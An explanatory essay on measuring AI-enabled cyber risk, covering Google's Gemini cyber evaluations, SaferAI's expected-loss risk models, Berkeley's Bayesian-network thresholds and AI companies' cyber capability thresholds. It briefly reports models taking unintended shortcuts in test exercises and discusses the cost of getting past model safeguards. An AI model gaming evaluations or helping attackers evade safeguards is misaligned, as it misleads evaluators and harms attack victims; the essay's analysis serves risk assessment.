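Google drew on the 2025 method in its cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue hosted by MIT. The model set off the cyber alert, but Google concluded it had not reached the main threshold. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the same conclusion for the company's next major model and explains more of the reasoning.

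Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. Working with one or two specialists on each case, it estimated the cost of each of the seven stages and the proportion of each stage that AI could foreseeably automate. Calculating a cost score requires the second estimate, among other inputs. Google used this modelling to interpret its test results but left the estimates out of the report.

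The first of two sets of exercises had 50 exercises on single skills, 12 of them hard. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the hard ones, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found an unintended shortcut in two of them, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both properly. The second set was new and had 13 simulated multi-stage attacks that together covered all seven types in the basket. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them from beginning to end. Google's cybersecurity experts reviewed the evidence and decided that the model had met the alert threshold but not the main one.

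The way Google counted successes helps to explain how both results could be true. It gave a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each exercise and counted the exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain kind of step only 5% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

If an attack requires four such steps and the model gets one try at each, it will complete the attack about once in 160,000 attempts. Even 200 attempts would give it only about a 0.1% chance of success. A model can look very capable on single skills but be far too unreliable to chain them together. An attacker who could save their progress and retry each step separately would do much better, although repeated failures in a real network might alert the defenders.

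The result of 0 out of 13 is weak evidence about costs, which the method was designed to measure. A skilled person might supply what the model lacked, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Google considers that AI can save attackers resources through partial as well as full automation, but a model that completed three steps out of four in every simulated attack would also score 0 out of 13. The single-skill exercises are more relevant to an attacker who could do the fourth step, and Gemini 3 Pro could solve nearly all the hard ones.

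Google's experts may still have been right. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but did less well on hard ones, and an exercise on one skill is simpler than the same work in a defended network. But Google did not publish how much cheaper the model made a high-impact attack or how large a reduction would reach the threshold, and an outsider would need both figures to check the experts' conclusion.

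### Gemini 4 Argon and the cost of getting past safeguards

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, at first only to selected cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. Rodriguez and colleagues had used the work of finding flaws to illustrate an expensive stage of a cyberattack.

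Google also applies safeguards to models below the cyber threshold, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro, so a restricted release does not in itself show that a model has reached the threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on cyber threat models, the threshold, how much cyber misuse the safeguards cover, and how hard the safeguards are to get around.

Rodriguez and colleagues also proposed measuring a defence by how much it adds to the cost of an AI-assisted attack, and Google used its cost modelling of past attacks to estimate how well its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro would work. If a model cuts the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $60,000, but getting past its safeguards costs $25,000, an attacker planning one attack saves $15,000 instead of $40,000. If the same way around the safeguards works for ten attacks, it adds only $2,500 to each, and the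 attacker saves $37,500 per attack. The value of a safeguard therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices and blocks a way around it.

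## SaferAI's risk models: from step scores to expected losses

Cheaper attacks do more harm only if people attack more often, succeed more often or cause more damage each time. Google's cost estimates did not cover these effects. In December 2025, a team led by the non-profit SaferAI tried to estimate all three in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The team built risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack and calculated how much each would cost its victims in a year, with and without AI helping the attackers.

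Like Koessler and colleagues, the team objected that capability thresholds do not measure risk. A developer that adds safeguards when a model reaches a certain level cannot say how much they reduce the harm, or whether that is enough. With an estimate of the harm in dollars, policymakers could set a limit on it. Murray and colleagues warn that their first figures are too uncertain to use in decisions, so the study is mainly a trial of the method.

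### Nine attacks, four numbers each

Each risk model multiplies four numbers:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and a loss of $50 million. If AI raises each of the four numbers by 20%, the loss grows by a factor of 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07, to about $104 million. Of the four numbers, the stages of a kill chain affect only the chance of success.

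The team defined each scenario by a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. It classified attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). For methods, it started from Google DeepMind's seven attack types but found that some, such as phishing, describe one step rather than a whole attack.

| Scenario | Attacker | Target |
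|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| Data breach | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| Ransomware | OC3 | Small companies |
| Ransomware | OC3 | Large companies |
| Sabotage of infrastructure | OC4 | Small facilities |
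| Sabotage of infrastructure | OC4 | Large facilities |
| Espionage | OC5 | Governments and similar targets |

The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past and dropped unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. It also kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help noticeably. A finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios is therefore weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

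*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the method as designed to map all possible risk scenarios for an AI model. Nine scenarios fall far short of that, and Murray and colleagues accept that estimating the total risk would require many more. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), instead studies one scenario in depth, in which AI helps attackers write data-destroying programs that spread by themselves, as WannaCry did.

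### Why the team rejected attack trees

The team considered breaking down the chance of success with an attack tree for a typical network, which would represent all networks of that kind, but decided against it for three reasons. A single network would not show how AI's help varies from one network to another. Few data exist about particular network set-ups. And experts would have had to estimate an unmanageable number of probabilities, along with how each depended on the others.

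The team instead used the 14 tactics then in MITRE's ATT&CK. For each scenario, it kept only the tactics whose failure would clearly ruin the attack and treated them all as required. It sometimes gave the preparatory tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, a 100% chance of success, because an attack that fails there never starts. Failed preparation then reduces the number of attempts in the calculation.

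This turns MITRE's catalogue into a single large AND node, although the team avoids treating every tactic as necessary by choosing the tactics separately for each scenario. It also removes alternative routes at the level of tactics, an omission that security practitioners had criticised in the kill chain. If an intruder could bypass a tactic the team had marked as required, the calculated chance of success would be too low.

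Alternatives reappear one level down. The team divided some tactics into techniques, mainly where AI might help with one technique more than another, and combined them by one of three rules. AND and OR work as they do in an attack tree. For OR, with two independent techniques A and B, the published formula is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

This is the rule from Gadyatskaya's lecture, rearranged. The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both techniques succeed.

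Under the third rule, CHOICE, any one of the techniques would be enough, but the attacker can try only one. The chance of success then depends on which one attackers pick. If 60% of them pick a technique that works 25% of the time and the others pick one that works 15% of the time, 21% of attackers will succeed. Someone has to estimate that 60%, so the rule is open to the National Research Council's objection to expert probabilities for attackers' choices.

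### Multiplying the steps

To combine the tactics, Murray and colleagues start from a standard rule of probability:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Here s₁ is success at one tactic, s₂ success at the next, and the vertical bar means "given". The rule is always true, whether or not the steps are independent, because each probability takes account of everything before it. It is hard to use with experts, though, since a question about the tenth tactic would have to describe success at the other nine. The team therefore asked for the chance of success at each tactic given success at only the previous one, for an AI system with a particular benchmark score, B:

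P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

Murray and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent because an attack that fails at any tactic fails altogether. The versions are equivalent if attackers can succeed at a tactic only after succeeding at all the earlier ones, as in a strict sequence. But Murray and colleagues also say that the calculation need not follow the order of the attack, and that a tactic may occur several times. Without a strict sequence, the shortcut is valid only if, given that attackers managed the previous tactic, their success at earlier ones does not further change the estimate of their chances at the next.

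Differences in skill between groups can break this assumption. Suppose half of all groups are experts who succeed at any step 90% of the time, and half are beginners who succeed 10% of the time. The average chance at each step is 50%. A group that has just succeeded at one step is probably expert, so its chance at the next is 82%. A group that has succeeded at nine is almost certainly expert, so its chance at the tenth is about 90%. The estimated chance of completing a ten-step attack therefore depends heavily on how many of the earlier successes the analyst takes into account at each step.

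| What the analyst takes into account | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the steps are independent | 0.1% |
| Success at the previous step | 8% |
| Success at all earlier steps | 17% |

The shortcut is much more accurate than assuming independence, but in this example it still gives only half the true figure. The error in SaferAI's risk models should be smaller, because each scenario fixes the attacker's level and the experts consider the same AI system at every step. These conditions already account for part of why the steps succeed or fail together.

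### From a benchmark score to a probability

The team wanted tests that AI systems had not yet mastered, with tasks it could rank by difficulty and score without relying on another model. It picked two from about two dozen candidates. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. BountyBench lacks a reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and asked a security expert to check some of the results.

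To link a benchmark score to harm, the team asked experts to imagine an AI system that could do every task up to and including a particular one, and to estimate how likely attackers with that system would be to succeed at a given step. It asked similar questions about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The connection between the measured scores and the losses therefore comes from expert judgment.

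The scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors, and the team asked experts about five levels of ability for each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates, in two rounds. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. SaferAI estimated that this one scenario cost about $10,000 and took about eight weeks.

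To save effort, the team did not ask about any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. This is a reasonable way to find bottlenecks, but it misses gains spread over several easy steps. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time and AI makes all three certain, the attack's chance of success rises by 37%, but a calculation that kept those steps at 90% would show no change.

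A simulation then combined the estimates. For each probability, the team fitted a curve between 0 and 1 to the expert's answers. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it used a curve whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

For example, a fitted curve with a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 90 has an average of 30. The computer picked an expert at random, drew one value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a range of possible losses and their average.

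Taking all the values from one expert at a time keeps each expert's outlook intact. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four numbers and another thinks it changes none of them. The first expert's answers multiply the total by 16 and the second's leave it unchanged, so the average multiplier is 8.5. If the computer instead chose an expert separately for each number, the average would be about 5 (1.5⁴).

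### Nine experts and their simulated colleagues

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies, in two rounds. Between rounds, they discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Murray and colleagues call the group a convenience sample. Experts who worry about AI may have been more likely to accept, but nobody knows whether that affected the results.

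Experts who know they hold a minority view should give wider ranges. To check this, the team compared how far each expert's answers were from the group's average with how wide that expert's ranges were. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were much better than others at allowing for the chance that they were wrong. One expert estimated that a number would be a third as high with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure. Another once gave the same answer for every level of ability.

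The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their estimates of quantities diverged further as the imagined AI system became more capable. Part of the difference arises because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no fixed upper limit.

For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five invented cybersecurity specialists. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. To check this method, the team also ran the simulation on the scenario the nine people had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

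These gaps multiply, so if the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each half the human estimates, their total would be an eighth of the human total. If all three were 70% lower, it would be about a thirty-seventh. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

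People and simulated experts therefore agreed fairly well about the steps of the attack, which are what a kill chain describes. They disagreed about how many attackers there would be, how often they would attack, and how much the victims would lose. Dividing the attack into finer steps would do little to settle their disagreement about total losses.

The language model and the experts may have learned from the same published material, so their agreement on the steps is not proof of accuracy either. The simulated experts also made a logical error by sometimes estimating a lower risk from a more capable AI system than from a less capable one, even though their instructions said that the more capable system could also do all the easier tasks. The team suggests that the simulated experts may have been responding to how relevant each task was to the step, or that the team's own difficulty ranking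 was wrong.

### Higher risk in seven scenarios

Murray and colleagues compared three situations: attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and attackers with an AI system that could do every task in both benchmarks. They assumed that everyone in each scenario used AI fully. The best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and the risk generally rose further with a system that could do every task.

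Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase from AI that already existed. This is plausible, since AI can research recipients and write them personal messages. But this estimate has some of the weakest support from the benchmarks, because neither one tests deception. The simulated experts had to use an AI system's results on software exercises to infer how well it could deceive people.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell with current AI. The simulated experts' explanation was that the tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found that the estimates also fell because the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original data had. For example, suppose the number of attacks without AI is most likely 20 but could be anywhere from 10 to 90, with an average of 30. An estimator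 then predicts that AI will raise the most likely number to 22, with a range of 15 to 35. The average falls to 23, even though the estimator expected AI to increase attacks. The two reductions are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers, and the same flaw may have made some of the seven increases too small.

To see which of the four numbers mattered most, the team compared the logarithms of their changes, so that the contributions add up. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised the chance of success by 40%, the extra attackers would account for about two-thirds of the change. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to limit it. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

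The steps showed no consistent pattern either. Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Impact accounted for more of the change in success than the other tactics, but their importance varied between scenarios. In some scenarios, Initial Access became less likely to succeed with AI.

SaferAI also used the human estimates to find where attackers would fail most often. Without AI, gaining wider permissions (Privilege Escalation) was a tighter bottleneck than moving through the network (Lateral Movement). With the AI of late 2025, the order reversed. The estimates come from only nine people and cover one scenario, but such a shift is to be expected, because a step that AI makes much easier may no longer be the hardest.

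The team paired small and large targets to test whether AI would let attackers take on better-defended victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew faster at large facilities than at small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew more slowly.

### What the risk models leave out

The risk model treats each tactic as either succeeding or failing, but real intruders often succeed only partly. Getting into a network would count as a complete success even if the intruder left traces that helped defenders later. Stealing half the data would have to count as either a complete success or a failure.

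Repeated steps were especially demanding for the experts, who had to give a single probability covering every time an attacker uses a tactic. Suppose an intruder must move between machines four times, with a 70% chance of success each time. If the moves are independent, the chance of completing all four is 24%. If the first success reveals a method that works 95% of the time afterwards, the chance is 60%. An expert would have to work this out mentally, without knowing how many moves the attack needs.

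Rare, extreme losses are a more serious problem for setting a threshold. If 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is $1.1 million, and that one attack accounts for about 91% of the total loss. Experts who think about typical attacks could easily miss most of the expected loss. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a given amount. California's law, for example, defines catastrophic risk partly by events that cause more than $1 billion in damage, and an annual average does not show how likely such an event is.

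The team also held defences constant as AI improved, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true when the defender is a small company, but it is less obviously true for a large bank. The team further assumed that attackers could use an AI system's full abilities despite any safeguards the developer had added. The method could account for safeguards by including the chance that an attacker gets past them. In the earlier example, AI raised annual losses by $54 million. If only half the attackers, chosen at random, could get past the safeguards, the increase would be $27 million.

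The method can't estimate the risk from entirely new kinds of attack. If no amateurs currently attack a certain kind of facility, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any factor for AI assistance still gives zero. Experts would have to guess an absolute number of attackers, with no similar past attacks for comparison.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) discusses several of these problems. It reports on a workshop of 22 experts, and its authors include members of SaferAI and of a rival project at Berkeley. It points out that risk models with incomplete coverage tend to give a *lower* bound on risk. A lower bound can help a defender choose between protections, but a threshold meant to guarantee safety needs an upper bound. SaferAI's figures are even harder to interpret, because the missing scenarios make the total too low, while the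 assumptions of fixed defences and unrestricted access may make each scenario's estimate too high.

### The dispute over independence

Another difficulty is that the calculation multiplies the four numbers as if they were separate, when they may affect one another. In an online discussion of the study, a commenter called Fabien asked whether the number of attacks would rise sharply if an attack became very profitable, and whether defenders would spend more if they were losing too much money.

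Suppose that a successful attack costs its victim either $1 million or $3 million, with equal likelihood. Bigger profits attract more criminals, so there are 100 successful attacks a year if the cost is $1 million and 500 if it is $3 million. On average there are 300 attacks at $2 million each, and multiplying the averages gives a loss of $600 million. The true expected loss is

(100 × $1 million + 500 × $3 million) ÷ 2 = $800 million.

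If high losses instead led companies to improve their defences, making expensive attacks rarer, multiplying the averages would give too high a figure.

Krys, a co-author of the study, agreed with the criticism and wrote, "A limiting assumption of our risk models is that all parameters are independent." In the study, however, each step's probability depends on success at the previous step. Krys said the team could link the numbers with copulas, mathematical functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. Experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

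The work this takes grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues calculate that five numbers form ten pairs that might be linked, and ten numbers form 45. They nevertheless say that most risk models assume independence with little justification. An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others too, so errors in estimating its abilities are likely to affect many steps at once.

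Fabien also questioned whether the breakdown is needed at all. One could instead describe the AI system to cybersecurity experts and ask them directly for the annual loss, and they could allow for profits, defences and anything else they thought important. If experts agree on all the narrow questions but would disagree about the total, the breakdown may hide their disagreement in a formula that someone else chose.

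Krys replied that experts had told the team that narrow questions were easier to answer. Experts often interpreted even these questions differently, he said, and with a broad question they might imagine different attacks without realising it. He cited a standard textbook that supports breaking questions down, but acknowledged that its evidence was old and might not apply here. He was also unsure whether better answers to narrow questions still gave a better overall estimate once they were combined. The team hoped to try both approaches and use the direct estimates to check the detailed ones, but had not had the time or money.

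Fabien's objection is strong when the goal is to set a threshold, because a threshold depends on the total and nobody has shown that the detailed method estimates the total better. A direct estimate would be less useful to defenders, who need to know where the risk comes from. It would also be harder to challenge, since a critic can dispute a probability in SaferAI's calculation but has little to examine in an expert's overall impression. Asking half of a group for the total and the other half for the parts would at least show how far the two methods differ.

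### When AI outgrows the benchmarks

The team had looked for benchmarks that AI had not mastered, but AI soon mastered one of them, Cybench. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, and Murray and colleagues used a figure of 55% for the best AI when they ran their simulations in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.6's near-perfect result in 2026 isn't directly comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 had 30 attempts at each task and the risk models assume one, but by then AI was much closer to the level of ability that the experts had to imagine in 2025.

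Scores on BountyBench started lower than those on Cybench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5% of BountyBench's tasks in February 2025, and the best system in the study solved 12.5%. The human experts' risk estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench's tasks are harder and closer to real attacks. A perfect score on Cybench alone would therefore not produce the study's highest risk estimates.

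Once an AI system can do every task in both benchmarks, the risk models produce the same estimate for it as for any stronger system. The experts were also least certain about that level of ability, so the estimates were least reliable where a developer would most need them. Krys said the reliance on two benchmarks was probably the approach's main limitation, and that the team was adding other evidence, including cyber ranges and records of real incidents.

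### Berkeley's proposal: the chance of crossing a line

To turn an expected loss in dollars into a threshold, someone has to choose how large a loss is too large. A month after the SaferAI study, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed first describing the unacceptable outcome and then estimating how likely it is (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026). They objected that companies' cyber thresholds treat danger as yes or no and use vague terms such as "meaningful".

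Jackson and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain conditions. Each condition has a table giving its probability for every combination of the conditions that influence it. When new evidence changes one probability, the computer recalculates the rest. SaferAI also stores its risk models as Bayesian networks, and the two groups differ mainly in what they include. SaferAI follows an attack through its steps to a financial loss. Jackson and colleagues include defences alongside attackers' abilities and end with a node for the threshold, whose states might be low, medium, high and intolerable.

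Their sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up, or that causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat. They illustrate it with a diagram of phishing, in which how well AI writes and how well email filters work both affect whether an employee opens a malicious message.

A simplified version shows how the calculation works. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in automated, personalised messages, against 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose that filters let through 20% of the personalised messages and 10% of the ordinary ones, and that a fifth of all phishing messages are personalised. (These three figures are invented.) The chance that a message leads to a click is

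0.2 × 0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.12 ≈ 3.1%.

If AI raises the share of personalised messages to 60%, the chance rises to about 7%. If better filters then let through only 5% of those messages, the chance falls to 2.1%, below its original level. The analyst can also reason backwards from a click. With 60% personalised messages and the original filters, a clicked message has a 93% chance of being personalised.

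To turn this into a threshold, officials might decide that a 5% click rate is intolerable. If experts see a 40% chance that personalised messages will reach 60% of the total before filters improve, and expect the click rate to reach 5% in that case but not otherwise, the chance of an intolerable click rate is 40%. Officials would still have to decide whether 40% is high enough to delay a release. The network makes the uncertainty visible, but officials then need a cut-off for the probability as well as one for the click rate.

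The network improves on SaferAI's first risk models by including defences. In the same research that measured clicks on AI-written messages, another AI model detected more than 97% of phishing messages without a false alarm. A threshold based only on how well AI writes such messages would not account for that detection. The network also lets an analyst change one condition at a time to find out which has the most effect, and so which abilities a developer should watch most closely.

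However, the proposal is much less developed than SaferAI's study. Jackson and colleagues describe the phishing network as an illustration and do not use it to estimate how close any AI system is to the threshold. They concede that their sample threshold has some of the faults they criticise in companies' thresholds. They also concede that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, a task SaferAI gave to its experts.

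Data are another difficulty. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020, but the count does not show how many involved AI. Security companies may also exaggerate threats that their products address. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a network by giving it earlier data and checking whether it would have predicted later events, such as a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Someone would also have to revise the network's structure regularly as attacks changed.

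Larger networks soon run into the problem that led SaferAI to reject attack trees. If six conditions influence an outcome and each has three possible states, the outcome's table needs probabilities for 3⁶ = 729 combinations. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues add that a standard Bayesian network cannot represent loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. They expect analysts to need several risk models for different purposes, and suggest that whether the models agree on which protections work best may matter more than whether they agree on the size of the loss.

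Neither project determines how much risk is too much. Jackson and colleagues describe that as a choice for society rather than a statistical question, and they doubt that the people most exposed will have much influence over it. Most victims of cyberattacks never agreed to the risk, and public pressure on the companies and governments that control it may take years to have any effect.

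## Company thresholds written around bottlenecks

AI developers release new models every few months, so they cannot wait for society to agree on how much cyber risk is too much. Each company sets its own capability thresholds, usually in a sentence or two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the thresholds that six member companies had in place in January 2026. Most describe either a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself.

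The table shortens five of the six companies' definitions. The sixth, Google DeepMind's, refers to expected harm and names no particular ability. Several of the definitions mention hardened targets, which are systems that their owners have set up and updated to resist attack. OpenAI was still using the same definition of Critical in September 2026. The rest of the wording dates from January and may have changed since.

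| Company and level | What a model does at this level | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate the work of exploiting them | Both |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of unknown flaws, developing complex malware or running large, hidden intrusions | Any one, or something comparable |
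| Meta | Takes over a well-protected company network automatically; finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them; or causes widespread economic damage through fraud | Any one |
| Microsoft, High | Gives a low- to medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Examples only |
| Microsoft, Critical | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help with finding and exploiting major flaws, or enables a well-resourced expert to attack hardened targets in new ways | Either |
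| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Either, or another way of removing the bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Either |

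### Bottlenecks, abilities and outcomes

Of these thresholds, only OpenAI's High level mentions bottlenecks, specifically bottlenecks to *scaling* attacks. Suppose a criminal group has enough people to run 50 intrusions a year, but its one specialist finds only five usable flaws. A model that found the other 45 would allow ten times as many intrusions, even if none was more sophisticated. A model that helped the rest of the group work twice as fast would not increase the number of intrusions. The definition therefore covers an increase in the number of attacks, which Goemans and colleagues' definition of uplift left out. But it does not list the bottlenecks or specify how much attacks would have to increase, so the company's analysts have to decide both.

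Amazon's threshold requires both of its two steps, so a model that only helped people exploit published flaws would stay below it, even though many attackers need nothing more. In contrast, a model could meet Anthropic's definition by excelling at any one of the examples it gives. However, if the LessWrong post on Claude Opus 4.6 is right that Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, the Forum's list makes the company's commitment look firmer than it was.

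Microsoft has four levels, and the lower ones depend partly on how far along an attack the model can help. At the Low level, a model can gather public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. At Medium, it can partly automate tasks such as choosing targets and planning, but not the attack itself. The wording for High and Critical is less clear. Microsoft gives discovering chains of unknown flaws as an example of High, and helping a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws as a sign of Critical. A model that helped a low-skilled attacker find and exploit a chain of major unknown flaws would fit both descriptions.

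Microsoft's Critical level also covers experts with plenty of resources. The Forum notes that company policies generally contain little about such attackers, although these attackers may be able to do the most harm.

According to the policy extracts that METR compiled, Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, identifies scenarios that could lead to it, and asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" any of them. This resembles an attack tree in which the scenarios are alternative branches. A strict reading of "uniquely" could make the test very lenient, because if two companies each had a model that could enable the same scenario, neither model would do so uniquely.

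One of Meta's outcomes also depends on how fast defenders work. If a model needs 10 days to find and exploit a flaw and defenders need 14 to find and patch it, the model reaches the threshold. If defenders cut their time to 7 days, the same model no longer does. This is reasonable, since the danger has fallen, but Meta has to track the defenders' speed as well as the model's.

Amazon's threshold has a similar problem because it counts only the help a model gives beyond publicly available research and tools, including other companies' AI models. If ten successive models are each 20% more useful to attackers than the last, none may look like a material change, even though the tenth is about six times as useful as what attackers had before the first (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Google DeepMind avoids this by comparing its models with a world without generative AI.

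### Three kinds of assessment

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers can compare it with earlier models, test it on known bottlenecks and simulate a threat scenario. They usually do so in that order, because the first takes the least work and the last takes the most.

The Forum suggests that, after a first filter by computing power, a company test its new model against a reference model it already understands, to establish whether the new one is materially different. If the new model does no better, the company's earlier judgment of the risk probably still holds.

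The Forum acknowledges that models may have seen test material during training, and that a test can become too easy to measure further progress. Both have happened with ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest reasoning setting, so a much stronger successor could only equal that score.

The second kind, the bottleneck assessment, should establish whether a model can do hard parts of an attack "significantly better than other available baseline resources". The Forum suggests five tasks:

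1. Help plan an attack, for example by collecting information about a target.
2. Discover a new way to exploit a previously unknown flaw.
3. Develop complex malware.
4. Escalate privileges, for example by moving through a network.
5. Plan and carry out a whole attack on a hardened target without help.

The first four are steps in an attack, and the fifth is a complete attack that may include all of them. The fourth also combines two tactics, gaining wider permissions and moving through a network. In SaferAI's ransomware estimates, AI reversed which of the two was harder, and a single score for both could hide such a change.

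Developers often test for bottlenecks with capture-the-flag exercises. The Forum points out that these exercises specify exactly what to look for, while a real attacker's situation is much less clear. Companies also give their models different tools and instructions, which makes the results hard to compare. A model's score on its own does not show how much further a person would get with its help. To measure that, a developer needs a controlled trial in which some participants use the model and others use, say, a search engine.

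A simulated threat scenario should show whether the steps of an attack work together. The Forum recommends describing in detail the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Developers can then test a model on a cyber range, as the UK government does, or talk through an incident in a tabletop exercise. Testing on a range is closer to a real attack than testing a single skill, but the range may have no defenders. The Forum accepts that realistic scenarios are hard to define, and developers can only simulate the ones they have thought of.

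Running the cheap tests first saves money, but the developer may never discover a mistake made at an early stage. If the comparison and the bottleneck assessment each wrongly clear 10% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent, 19% of dangerous models will never reach the simulation. A developer could find out how often this happens by occasionally simulating an attack with a model that the earlier tests cleared.

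### A "constellation" of evidence

The Forum thinks a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends a holistic assessment based on cumulative evidence, and describes the abilities in its five tasks as "a constellation of factors" to consider together. It has no formula for this and says the right combination of evidence remains unclear.

Neither success at any one task nor success at every task is a sensible threshold, because the danger depends on how the tasks fit together. Suppose a model does well at planning, malware and privilege escalation but cannot discover new flaws or complete an attack alone. It would cross a threshold that required any one of these five tasks, but not one that required all five. An attacker who can use a published flaw does not need the model to discover one, so the model's three skills might be all the help that attacker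 needs, though they might be useless against a target with no published flaws.

The best argument for judgment is that a count of successes ignores which steps an attacker can skip or get done elsewhere. Judgment also lets assessors discount a misleading score. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory instead. Under a mechanical rule, the result would have counted. OpenAI's staff saw that it might partly reflect memory and built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

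Fixed formulas also become outdated quickly. The Forum's list of published tests its members cited includes CVE-Bench, which OpenAI had used to assess High cyber capability. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the test because its models did too well on it. A policy that tied the threshold to that test would have needed rewriting within months. Microsoft prefers descriptions to numbers for a related reason. In a passage quoted by METR, it says descriptions offer flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing.

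The objection is that two companies could each follow their own policy, see identical results, and reach opposite conclusions. Several thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum concedes that developers have to decide for themselves what these words mean. Suppose one model raises a group's chance of success from 2% to 6%, and another raises a different group's chance from 50% to 54%. The first model triples the chance, while the second increases it by only 8%. But if each group makes 1,000 attempts, each model would add 40 successful attacks. A company could reasonably call both increases significant, or only the first.

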